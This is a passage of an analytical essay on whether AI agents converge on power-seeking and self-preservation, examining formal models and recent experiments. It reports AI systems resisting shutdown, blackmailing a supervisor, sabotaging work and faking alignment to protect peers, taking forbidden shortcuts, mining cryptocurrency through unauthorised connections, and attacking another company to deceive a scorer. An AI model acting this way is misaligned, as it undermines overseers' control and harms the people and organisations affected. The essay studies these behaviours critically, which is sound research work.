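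| What the agent wants | Value of 0.8 | It seizes the mine if |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible, with every unit equally valuable | 0.8 | p is above 0.8 |
| As much as possible, with diminishing returns (value is the square root of the amount) | 0.89 | p is above 0.89 |
| At least 0.8 | 1 | never has a reason to |
| The whole output and nothing less | 0 | p is above 0 |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise predict that agents will trade only while trading gains them more than force would. They were replying to the AI researcher Mark Waser, who had argued that cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal. They accept this if trade is the easiest way for a machine to get resources from people, but they expect that to be true only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. In the example, p is close to 1 for a very powerful machine, so the first two agents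 seize the mine. The third still has no reason to seize it, because it gains nothing from the remaining 0.2, though if p is exactly 1, it has no reason to trade either.

Seizure can be much less attractive when there are many powerful parties. Suppose ten parties each own a mine that produces 1 unit, and each offers the agent 0.8 units, or 8 in total. If the agent seizes one mine and the other nine owners refuse to deal with it, it ends up with 1 unit at most. If it tries to seize all ten at once, with an independent probability p of winning each contest, and loses everything if it fails once, its expected gain is 10 × p¹⁰. This exceeds 8 only if p is above about 0.98, even if the agent values every unit equally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model cannot represent this boycott, because in their model an action in one region does not change how people in another behave. The threat of a boycott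 works only if the other owners find out about the seizure and are willing to give up their own gains from trade.

However, powerful neighbours can also make trade less reliable. If the owners have only a 0.7 chance of keeping the bargain, trade is worth 0.56 to an agent that values every unit equally, so that agent seizes the mine if p is above 0.56. The agent that needs only 0.8 now has a reason to seize it too if p is above 0.7, which is Hobbes's point about insecurity. So knowing how much agents want is not enough to predict whether they will fight in a world of many powerful parties. We would also need to know how likely an attack is to succeed, how others would respond and whether agreements hold.

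Agents may therefore gain by making themselves trustworthy. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) notes, as Bostrom does, that this could lead an agent to change its own goals. Suppose an agent would have a 0.9 chance of seizing the mine if the owners trusted it. If they can see that it values every unit equally and would attack, they refuse to trade and post guards, which lowers its chance to 0.5. If it can verifiably change its goals so that it will never break an agreement, they offer it 0.8 of the mine. It then gets more of what it originally wanted by giving up the goal that would have led it to attack. An agent with near-absolute power has little reason to make this change, because it can take the mine whether or not the owners trust it.

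## From randomly drawn goals to goals acquired in training

Whether an agent would rather trade for a mine or seize it depends on what it wants, and developers influence what it wants by training it. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a system tries out actions and the training algorithm makes it more likely to repeat those that earn reward. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) attempted this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asking whether an agent that acquires its goal in training would still tend to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

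### Goals that fit the training

A trained agent may not pursue the goal its developers rewarded. Experimenters trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. During training, the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level therefore led to the same behaviour. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

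Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from this set, with every member equally likely. They then put the agent in a state it never visited in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Both options lead only to states that it also never visited in training.

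Suppose a robot trained in a warehouse is placed in an unfamiliar building, where it can shut down or walk into a hall leading to three rooms, each of which locks behind it. In this model, the robot collects the reward for shutdown only once but a room's reward at every step it spends there. It reaches a room on its second step, so with a discount rate of 0.9, a room is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 times its per-step reward.

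One goal that fits the training might give shutdown a reward of 10, the hall 0 and the rooms 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Shutting down is worth 10 and the best room is worth 9, so the robot shuts down. If we swap shutdown's reward with that of any room, that room is worth 90 and shutdown at most 1, so the robot stays on. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. It follows from Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable decision procedures that at least three quarters of the goals in the set favour staying on.

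With n suitable states instead of three rooms, the share is at least n/(n + 1). A state is suitable if the agent can keep returning to it and is patient enough that the discounted visits add up to more than one. A room that the robot first reaches on its tenth step is suitable at a discount rate of 0.9 but not at 0.8. Krakovna and Kramar's addition to the earlier theorem is the claim that the swaps do not change the agent's behaviour in training.

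### What would break the result

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, and say they would like to see later work relax them and investigate how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal. This fails if its behaviour comes from a collection of habits that serve no single goal.
- The goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set. This fails if training favours some compatible goals over others.
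- There are finitely many states and actions. The proof counts rearrangements, so an infinite environment would need another way to measure "most".
- No reward is negative. This fails if the agent finds some states worse than nothing.
- The agent is patient. This fails if it discounts so steeply that no state counts as suitable.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. This fails if the robot can walk back to its old warehouse.

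The assumption about negative rewards has a large effect because shutdown pays only once. Suppose the rewards for all the new states are independent and uniformly distributed, and the discount rate is still 0.9:

| Range of rewards | How often shutdown pays | Probability that the robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Once | Less than 0.01% |
| 0 to 1 | At every later step | 27.5% |
| −1 to 0 | Once | About 95% |

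The first and last rows show the same reversal that Martin and colleagues found for AIXI. So in this model, the modeller's choice of zero point can matter more than the number of rooms.

The proof also needs a condition that is not on the list. Krakovna and Kramar reason that rewards in unvisited states do not change the rewards the agent received in training, so swapping them always produces another compatible goal. This is correct if the agent could not have reached those states during training, as in CoinRun, where an agent can't walk from one level into another. But suppose the warehouse has a one-way door to the new building, and the robot stayed in the warehouse throughout training, receiving a reward of 1 at every step for a total of 10. Going through the door to shut down is worth only 9 under the original goal, so staying was optimal. But going through the door to the best room is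 worth 81 under any of the swapped goals. The robot would have gone, so its behaviour in training rules those goals out. Of these four goals, only the one that favours shutdown remains in the set, although all six listed assumptions hold for the goals in this example.

### Whether the agent could easily have wanted something else

Thorstad thinks the most natural reading of the original theorems is a claim about luck. On this reading, an agent that wants to shut down could easily have had its values arranged differently, so developers who train many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. He finds this claim hard to assess because the model of Turner and colleagues includes neither training nor the learning of values. He grants that different parents and genes might have given him different values, but he does not think it is mainly luck that he would rather help an old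 lady than rob her.

Krakovna and Kramar do include training, but only as a filter. It removes goals that conflict with what the agent did, and doesn't otherwise affect how the agent values states it hasn't seen. Suppose developers train a robot to shut down on request in 500 buildings. Shutdown in the 501st building is a new state, so in their model, the robot could assign it any value. A robot that had learned something general from the first 500 would probably shut down there too.

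Thorstad expects capable systems to learn such general lessons. He accepts that simple agents pick up the wrong goals. For example, one agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful learned to chop them down as fast as possible, and then deforested new environments. But he argues that such errors become rarer and less extreme as systems become more capable and train on a broader range of situations. He asked GPT-4o, a language model that he says is far from the best, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons.

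This is good evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan. It is weaker evidence about what an agent will do, because an agent that did not care about people could give the same answer if it understood what they wanted to hear. But Thorstad's objection to the theorems does not depend on this optimism. Even if training often produces bad goals, we need to know which ones it produces, and we cannot learn that by counting rearrangements.

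### Counting functions and counting networks

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize a related argument by Joe Carlsmith about "schemers", AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims so that they can pursue other goals later. According to this argument, many different goals could motivate a schemer, whereas an honest system needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

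Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They describe an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. If training picked at random from all the functions that fit the 992 examples, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any other problem right. But networks trained this way do generalise to new problems.

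Networks can represent the bad functions. Other researchers deliberately trained image classifiers that were almost perfect on the training examples and close to chance on new ones. Ordinary training on the same examples produced a network that classified 98.5 per cent of new ones correctly. Bad solutions therefore existed nearby, but ordinary training did not produce them.

This is a serious problem for Krakovna and Kramar's random draw, which makes the same assumption about goals that the addition example refutes for functions. The problem removes a reason to expect that trained agents won't accept shutdown, though it doesn't show that they will.

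Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that one should count networks rather than functions. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and many settings of the parameters can compute the same function. Suppose 1,000 settings fit the training examples, of which 900 compute addition and the other 100 each compute a different wrong function. Addition is then one of 101 functions, but a randomly chosen setting has a 90% chance of computing it. Simple functions tend to have more settings, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise.

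The repaired argument is harder to use because reaching a conclusion about shutdown requires knowing what share of the settings that fit an agent's training would make it stay on in a new situation. Nobody knows how to calculate this for a large network. One commenter thinks the desired goals would still be heavily outnumbered, but another asks why that reasoning doesn't also rule out the many things deep learning does successfully.

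*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an essay on the same dispute, concludes that counting possibilities tells us little until we know what process selects among them. In the discussion below the essay, the author compares possible minds to possible animals. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any produce legs. Animals that intelligent usually do have legs, because evolution doesn't pick sequences at random. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less evidence the further it departs from how developers actually train systems. The essay's most persistent critic puts the starting odds of a friendly AI extremely low, but agrees that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes those odds.

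The example of legs is only partly reassuring. Legs are common among animals because they help with finding food, escaping predators and reaching mates, which is much the same reason Bostrom expects resource acquisition to be common among intelligent agents. A selection process can favour a generally useful means even if goals are not drawn at random.

### What training leaves open

Defenders of convergence can give up the assumption that goals are drawn at random and still point out that training does not determine what an agent will do in new situations, as CoinRun shows. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. The fix was easy because the experimenters knew which two goals they had to tell apart.

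Belrose and Pope doubt that there is always a fact about which goal a system has. On the view they call goal reductionism, attributing a goal to something only describes a pattern in its behaviour. For example, flies are often the only small black dots in a frog's surroundings, so evolution cannot select frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots. They think there is no precise inner goal for evolution to get right, so it only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

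That may be the right account of a frog's mind, but it doesn't predict whether the frog will snap at a black pellet. The corresponding question for an AI system is what it will do when it can gain something that was never available in training. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns of behaviour will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

Training may constrain an agent's goals even less if the agent knows it is being trained. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with undesirable long-term goals would behave as people prefer as long as it expected them to penalise it otherwise. It would therefore earn high reward, and training would strengthen the goals that led it to seek that reward. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay concludes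 more generally that every goal is compatible with good performance in training, because an agent with any goal can give the right answers as a means to it.

If so, the training-compatible set would include almost every goal. But this argument cannot independently support convergence, because it assumes that agents with almost any goal will protect their goals and wait for a chance to pursue them. It also applies only to agents that already plan far ahead and know enough about their situation to do this, unlike the CoinRun agent. If training shapes an agent's goals before the agent is capable of such planning, it may never have a hidden goal to protect.

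### Planning, habit and imitation

Alexander Turner, the first author of both papers on power-seeking tendencies, now thinks people should not use his early results to forecast what reinforcement learning will produce. In 2024 he wrote that he was proud of the mathematics but sometimes imagined retracting the first paper, because it might mislead people into thinking optimal policies were relevant to such forecasts. He had more hope for the second, written with Tadepalli, whose results do not require trained agents to be even approximately optimal. But by 2024 he was citing both papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments.

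Turner mainly objects that the first paper treats reward as the agent's goal. He points out that in most modern reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that controls how strongly the algorithm changes the network after each attempt. The network may never represent that number or try to increase it.

He made a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar's paper. He and others had studied a network that controlled a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. Most reward functions that fit this training would send the mouse to neither the cheese nor the corner in new mazes, but the mouse tended to go to the corner and look for cheese once there. Krakovna replied that she and Kramar did not claim to predict behaviour in general from the compatible set, only a tendency to seek power. But their figure of n/(n + 1) comes from the random draw. If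 the draw is a poor guide to where the mouse goes, we need some other reason to trust what it implies about shutdown.

Training could produce such a tendency in at least three ways. An agent might work out that staying on would help it achieve a goal, which is the process the derivations describe. It might develop a habit of acquiring useful things because doing so often preceded reward. Or it might imitate people, who usually try to stay alive and often want money.

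An agent can acquire a habit in training without having a goal that the habit serves. Suppose developers train an agent on 100 equally common kinds of long office task. Getting an administrator's password raises the chance of success by ten percentage points in 80 of them and lowers it by five points in the other 20, so on average it raises the chance by seven points. If the agent sometimes asks for the password and can't tell the two groups of tasks apart, training will tend to make it ask more often. We can predict this without a distribution over all possible goals, since the developers know which tasks they chose. But we need to know which actions the agent tries, because training can't strengthen an action that never occurs.

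Training can lead an agent to value a means for its own sake, as in Thorstad's example of an agent trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to value keys as well as chests, and where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Someone who derived its behaviour from the goal of opening chests would expect it to stop once it had enough keys. So if long tasks reward acquiring resources, we may get agents that acquire far more than their goals require, or that acquire resources even when they have no use for them.

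Belrose and Pope hold that training shapes virtually all AIs, including those trained by reinforcement learning, to mimic some set of data, and that some data show behaviour we would describe as pursuing a goal. The human writing used to train a language model describes people who fight to survive, but also people who retire, give away their money or die for a cause. It may also include stories in which computers refuse to be switched off. Which of these the model imitates depends on the situation and its later training, and a theorem about the model's goals does not help us predict that.

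These differences matter in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a delivery robot has always recharged before setting out:

| Why it recharges | If recharging would make today's parcel late | If an unfamiliar power source would help |
|---|---|---|
| It plans how to deliver the parcel | It sets out at once | It uses the new source |
| Training reinforced a habit | It probably recharges anyway | It probably ignores the new source |
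| It imitates couriers | It does what couriers do when they are late | It uses the new source if couriers do |

One system can combine all three. A robot's language model might learn from human text, go through reinforcement learning on long tasks and then write out a plan before the robot acts. The plan might give a reason for recharging that has little to do with why the robot recharges, as can happen when a person explains a habit. If we only watch the robot when recharging helps, we can't tell whether it would stop when recharging no longer helped.

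## What tests of AI systems show

A robot that recharges out of habit and one that recharges because it plans ahead behave the same way as long as recharging helps. An informative test therefore changes whether a means is useful and checks whether the behaviour changes. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports such a test on ten language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

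### Useful and useless shortcuts

Each model did seven office jobs at a computer terminal. Every job had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt did not point out. In one job, the model had to keep cloud services running through a budget shortfall. It could scale them down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In two other jobs, the shortcut was to interfere with a scheduled shutdown.

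Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran every job under eight conditions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Six of the conditions, with 210 runs each, compare as follows:

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Works | 4 |
| Forbidden, with the stakes described as critical | Works | 4 |
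| Covered only by vague rules | Works | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | Works | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | Works | 1 |
| Forbidden | Blocked | 37 |

When the shortcut was permitted, models took it 17 times if it helped with the job and once if it didn't. This suggests that they usually took it because it was useful. Records of the runs also support this, since the model had tried the official procedure first in 74 of the 83 cases that looked like deliberate shortcuts. Describing the job as critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure made models about nine times as likely to take a forbidden shortcut.

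Even so, models left a useful and permitted shortcut alone in 193 of 210 runs. They rarely needed it, since they finished about 99 per cent of the jobs when the official procedure worked. When that procedure was blocked, they needed the shortcut to finish, but still didn't take it in 173 of 210 runs. Some may not have found a way to use it, but others plainly held back. In the budget job, for example, GPT-5.5 reported the 500-credit shortfall and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team.

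The two models had the same task and environment, so the difference must come from the models, perhaps from how much weight each gives to rules. This is Thorstad's point about agents that care about several things. Results varied widely across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Nobody could have deduced these differences from the tasks and environments.

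The main alternative explanation is that training has given some models a habit of finishing assignments by any available means. A small follow-up with the two Gemini models fits either explanation. When the official procedure was blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to four, although the shortcut was just as useful as before. Giving them an approved way to report being stuck also reduced it to four. It seems less likely that models took the shortcut because they recognised the test. They clearly mentioned that they might be in a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and took the shortcut in one of those, though they may have suspected it more often without writing it down.

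### Voting on one's own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace one AI system with another. They generated 1,000 scenarios with benchmark scores for both systems, and the proposed replacement always had the higher average, by up to five percentage points. Each model judged every scenario twice, once playing the installed system and once playing the replacement. A model's self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it sided with whichever system it was playing.

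The rate was above 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models. It ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast that answers without reasoning first. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 per cent. Models playing the installed system often cited switching costs that the scenario did not mention, but they dismissed the same costs when playing the newcomer.

An agent that wants the organisation to have the better system should give the same answer in both roles, so the argument for instrumental convergence does not predict a high rate, despite the rate's name. The agent might favour the newcomer, or it might decide that a small improvement doesn't justify the trouble of switching. A model that always sides with itself may value its own operation as a final goal, or it may be arguing as people do when they have a side to defend. The second explanation seems more likely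 to me, because the model has only just been given its role, and as the newcomer it has no existing position to preserve.

The effect of reasoning also counts against the idea that models work out that they need to survive to achieve their goals. If they did, we would expect more reasoning to make self-preservation more common, but Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had a self-preservation rate of 85.6 per cent when it answered directly and 41.6 per cent when it reasoned first. However, a model that reasons may be better at noticing what the experimenters are looking for.

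### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research published the best-known shutdown experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* in 2025. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes, they asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

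Asking the models to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if doing so interfered with its task reduced the figure to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda built a similar environment to find out why models resist. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately, not if it first tried to hand in its answers.

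| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes precedence over the problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

When given the clear statement, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, with 500 runs for each model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted because two of their instructions conflicted and it was unclear which mattered more. Palisade's researchers also think that something like a drive to complete the task explains much of the behaviour.

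This is a good test of one derivation. An agent that wants to submit its answers has a reason to stay on until it has submitted them, but not afterwards, like the machine that has delivered the milk. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved as the derivation predicts. If it had strongly valued its survival for its own sake, the news that a newer model would replace it should have changed its behaviour somewhat.

Commenters on the study disagreed about what the results imply for instrumental convergence. One argued that the models had followed its logic, but that a clear instruction had outweighed it. Another distinguished a narrow form, where a model resists because shutdown would stop its current task, from a general form, where training has led it to preserve itself whenever it can. The first replied that the general form is just the narrow one repeated across many tasks. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's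 thesis, but it means we can't learn much about the thesis from a single maths task.

The results are also harder to interpret because a model may suspect that it is being tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the cases where it failed to comply. It did so in 89 per cent of the smaller number of failures that followed an advance instruction to allow shutdown. A model that takes the shutdown message for a puzzle may try to get around it without believing that its own existence is at stake.

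### Blackmail and protecting other systems

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, placed models in fictional companies. In its most famous scenario, Claude 4 could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum essay on these experiments, models facing replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail even when their goals did not conflict with the company's. The essay treats this as a hint of a self-preservation instinct, and adds that explicit safety warnings did not reliably stop the behaviour. So the conflicting instructions that explain the maths test may not fully explain these results.

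But if no assigned goal requires the model to survive, we cannot derive the blackmail from the assigned goal either. Training might have given the model a goal that its replacement would not serve. The model might also be continuing a familiar story. A secret affair, a deadline and compromising emails make blackmail an obvious next step in the plot, and a model that has learned from human writing could take that step without any goal of its own. The experiment shows that a model will threaten somebody in such a situation, which is worrying whatever the explanation, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also note that changing how strongly models suspected a test changed their behavior.

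In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues studied behavior further removed from assigned goals. They report that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and five other models acted to protect another AI system from shutdown, for instance by introducing errors into their work or pretending to be aligned. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other system. The models learned about that system from documents in their environment.

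One could try to derive a model's protection of other AI systems from self-interest, since an ally might help later. But *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on a discussion forum, found no significant difference between protecting an AI system from shutdown and protecting a human employee from dismissal, which makes solidarity among machines a poor explanation. Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal I can't say that* (2026) suggests two other explanations. Models may learn loyalty and the will to survive from human writing, or they may treat deleting a useful colleague as a harm they were trained not to cause.

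### What models say at different stages of training

Yufei He and colleagues (2025) asked in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six categories, including evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and deceiving people. A second language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested.

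*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) applied the benchmark to 16 saved versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to follow the behaviour through training. The model first imitated example answers, then learned to prefer some answers to others, and finally received rewards for work that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

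| Stage of training | Tasks on which the model showed the behaviour, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 |
| After learning preferences | 29 |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 |
| Final version | 9 |

The count also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 27 tasks at the end of imitation training to 17 in the final version, after a full course of reinforcement learning. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct maths gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone.

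The numbers are rough. A second judge agreed with the first on about 69 per cent of answers on average, and on only 55 per cent at step 200, so the size of the peak is uncertain. The paper's abstract and main text also give different p-values for the overall fall, though all are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

A bigger problem is that some tasks prompt the model to produce the behaviour they measure. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt. It must give its plan, including "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that answers with a secret plan may only be following instructions. The fall could then mean that later training made the model less inclined to follow such instructions, or less inclined to express such ideas even though it still has them. Neither the rise nor the fall shows whether the model would choose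 these means to achieve a goal of its own.

### Computing power and test scores

Evidence about resource acquisition outside designed experiments comes from ROME, a software agent that a Chinese team trained on Alibaba Cloud. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, says that a firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty configuration, then found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. It had no instructions to do this and did not need to for its tasks. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training the agent to use tools.

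The agent acquired something widely useful, but that alone does not make it an instrumental goal. It is hard to see how cryptocurrency would help an agent pass the tests for a programming task, and the mining took processors away from training, whereas an agent that wanted computing power for its task would have used it for the task. ROME may instead have reproduced something from the code and terminal sessions it learned from, or found mining by chance while trying out commands. The report establishes that the agent took these actions, but the team does not trace a motive and did not run a comparison in which mining would have been useless or harmful to the agent's task.

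We know more about the motives behind an incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the agents' recorded reasoning. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They tried to pass anyway by looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As in the office jobs with a blocked procedure, the agents sought access to another company's computers as a means to a narrow end when they could not succeed legitimately.

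The agents also acted on a belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents had already found a way to produce answers that would have passed. Someone who derived their behaviour from the actual environment would have expected them to submit those answers and stop. Predicting the attack would have required knowing what the agents believed.

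The agents also did not consistently protect themselves. Some risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents recruiting others looked for those with little time left and pressed those who thought they had already spoiled their chances. Such agents had little to lose, but also little to gain for their own scores. METR attributes the agents' willingness to join the attack partly to a general inclination to help their peers. Its investigation did not cover how they acquired that inclination in training.

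### What a direct test would involve

To test whether different final goals lead to the same means, an experimenter should vary the goal and the environment one at a time, and write down what a derivation predicts in each case before running the agents.

Suppose an agent is sorting an archive, and a script will switch it off at noon. It can easily delay the script, and nothing else it cares about is affected. The predictions depend on its goal and on whether an equally good agent will take over:

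| Final goal | Nobody takes over at noon | Another agent takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The archive is sorted by evening | Delays shutdown | No reason to delay |
| This agent sorts the archive by evening | Delays shutdown | Delays shutdown |
| As many files as possible are sorted by noon | No reason to delay | No reason to delay |
| The office uses as little electricity as possible | Lets the script run | No preference, if both use the same amount |

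A model with a habit of staying on would tend to delay the shutdown script in every condition. If conflicting instructions caused the delays, the delays should disappear once the experimenter ranked the instructions. A model that imitates stories should respond to the wording, and delay less often if the prompt describes the shutdown as a routine end to a process. A model that suspects a test should respond to cues that the situation is artificial. The experimenter can vary the ranking, the wording and the cues without changing what the goal requires.

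The test would be sharper if it varied how much finished work the agent loses by delaying shutdown. Suppose the agent wants as many files sorted by evening as possible, and staying on would let it sort 60 more, but delaying the shutdown script scrambles some files it has already sorted. It should delay if it would lose fewer than 60 files and allow the shutdown if it would lose more. An agent acting out of habit would be unlikely to switch at exactly that point.

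How the agent gets its goal also matters. If the goal comes from a prompt, resisting shutdown is hard to tell apart from following an instruction too eagerly. An experimenter could instead train copies of one model towards different goals, then check in tasks without any shutdown that each copy had learned its intended goal. To support a claim about most goals, the experimenter would also have to decide in advance which goals to test and how to weight them. The experimenter could avoid the problem of counting all possible goals by sampling jobs that people actually give to agents, but the result would apply only to jobs of that kind.

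Existing work has done part of this. The maths test kept the task the same but delayed the shutdown until after the task was complete, and compliance rose, as a derivation would predict. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did more by testing ten models and varying whether a shortcut was useful, permitted or necessary. *SchemeArena* (2026) added an explicit long-term goal to its scenarios, and four models then schemed in 74 to 81 per cent of cases. But comparing a stated goal with no stated goal does not show whether different goals favour the same means.

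Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of usefulness within a task does not by itself establish convergence across final goals. The seven jobs in their study differ in their tools, rules and obstacles as well as their objectives, so both the goal and the environment change from one job to another. Giving agents several objectives in the same workspace, with the same shortcut available, would separate the effect of the goal from that of the environment.
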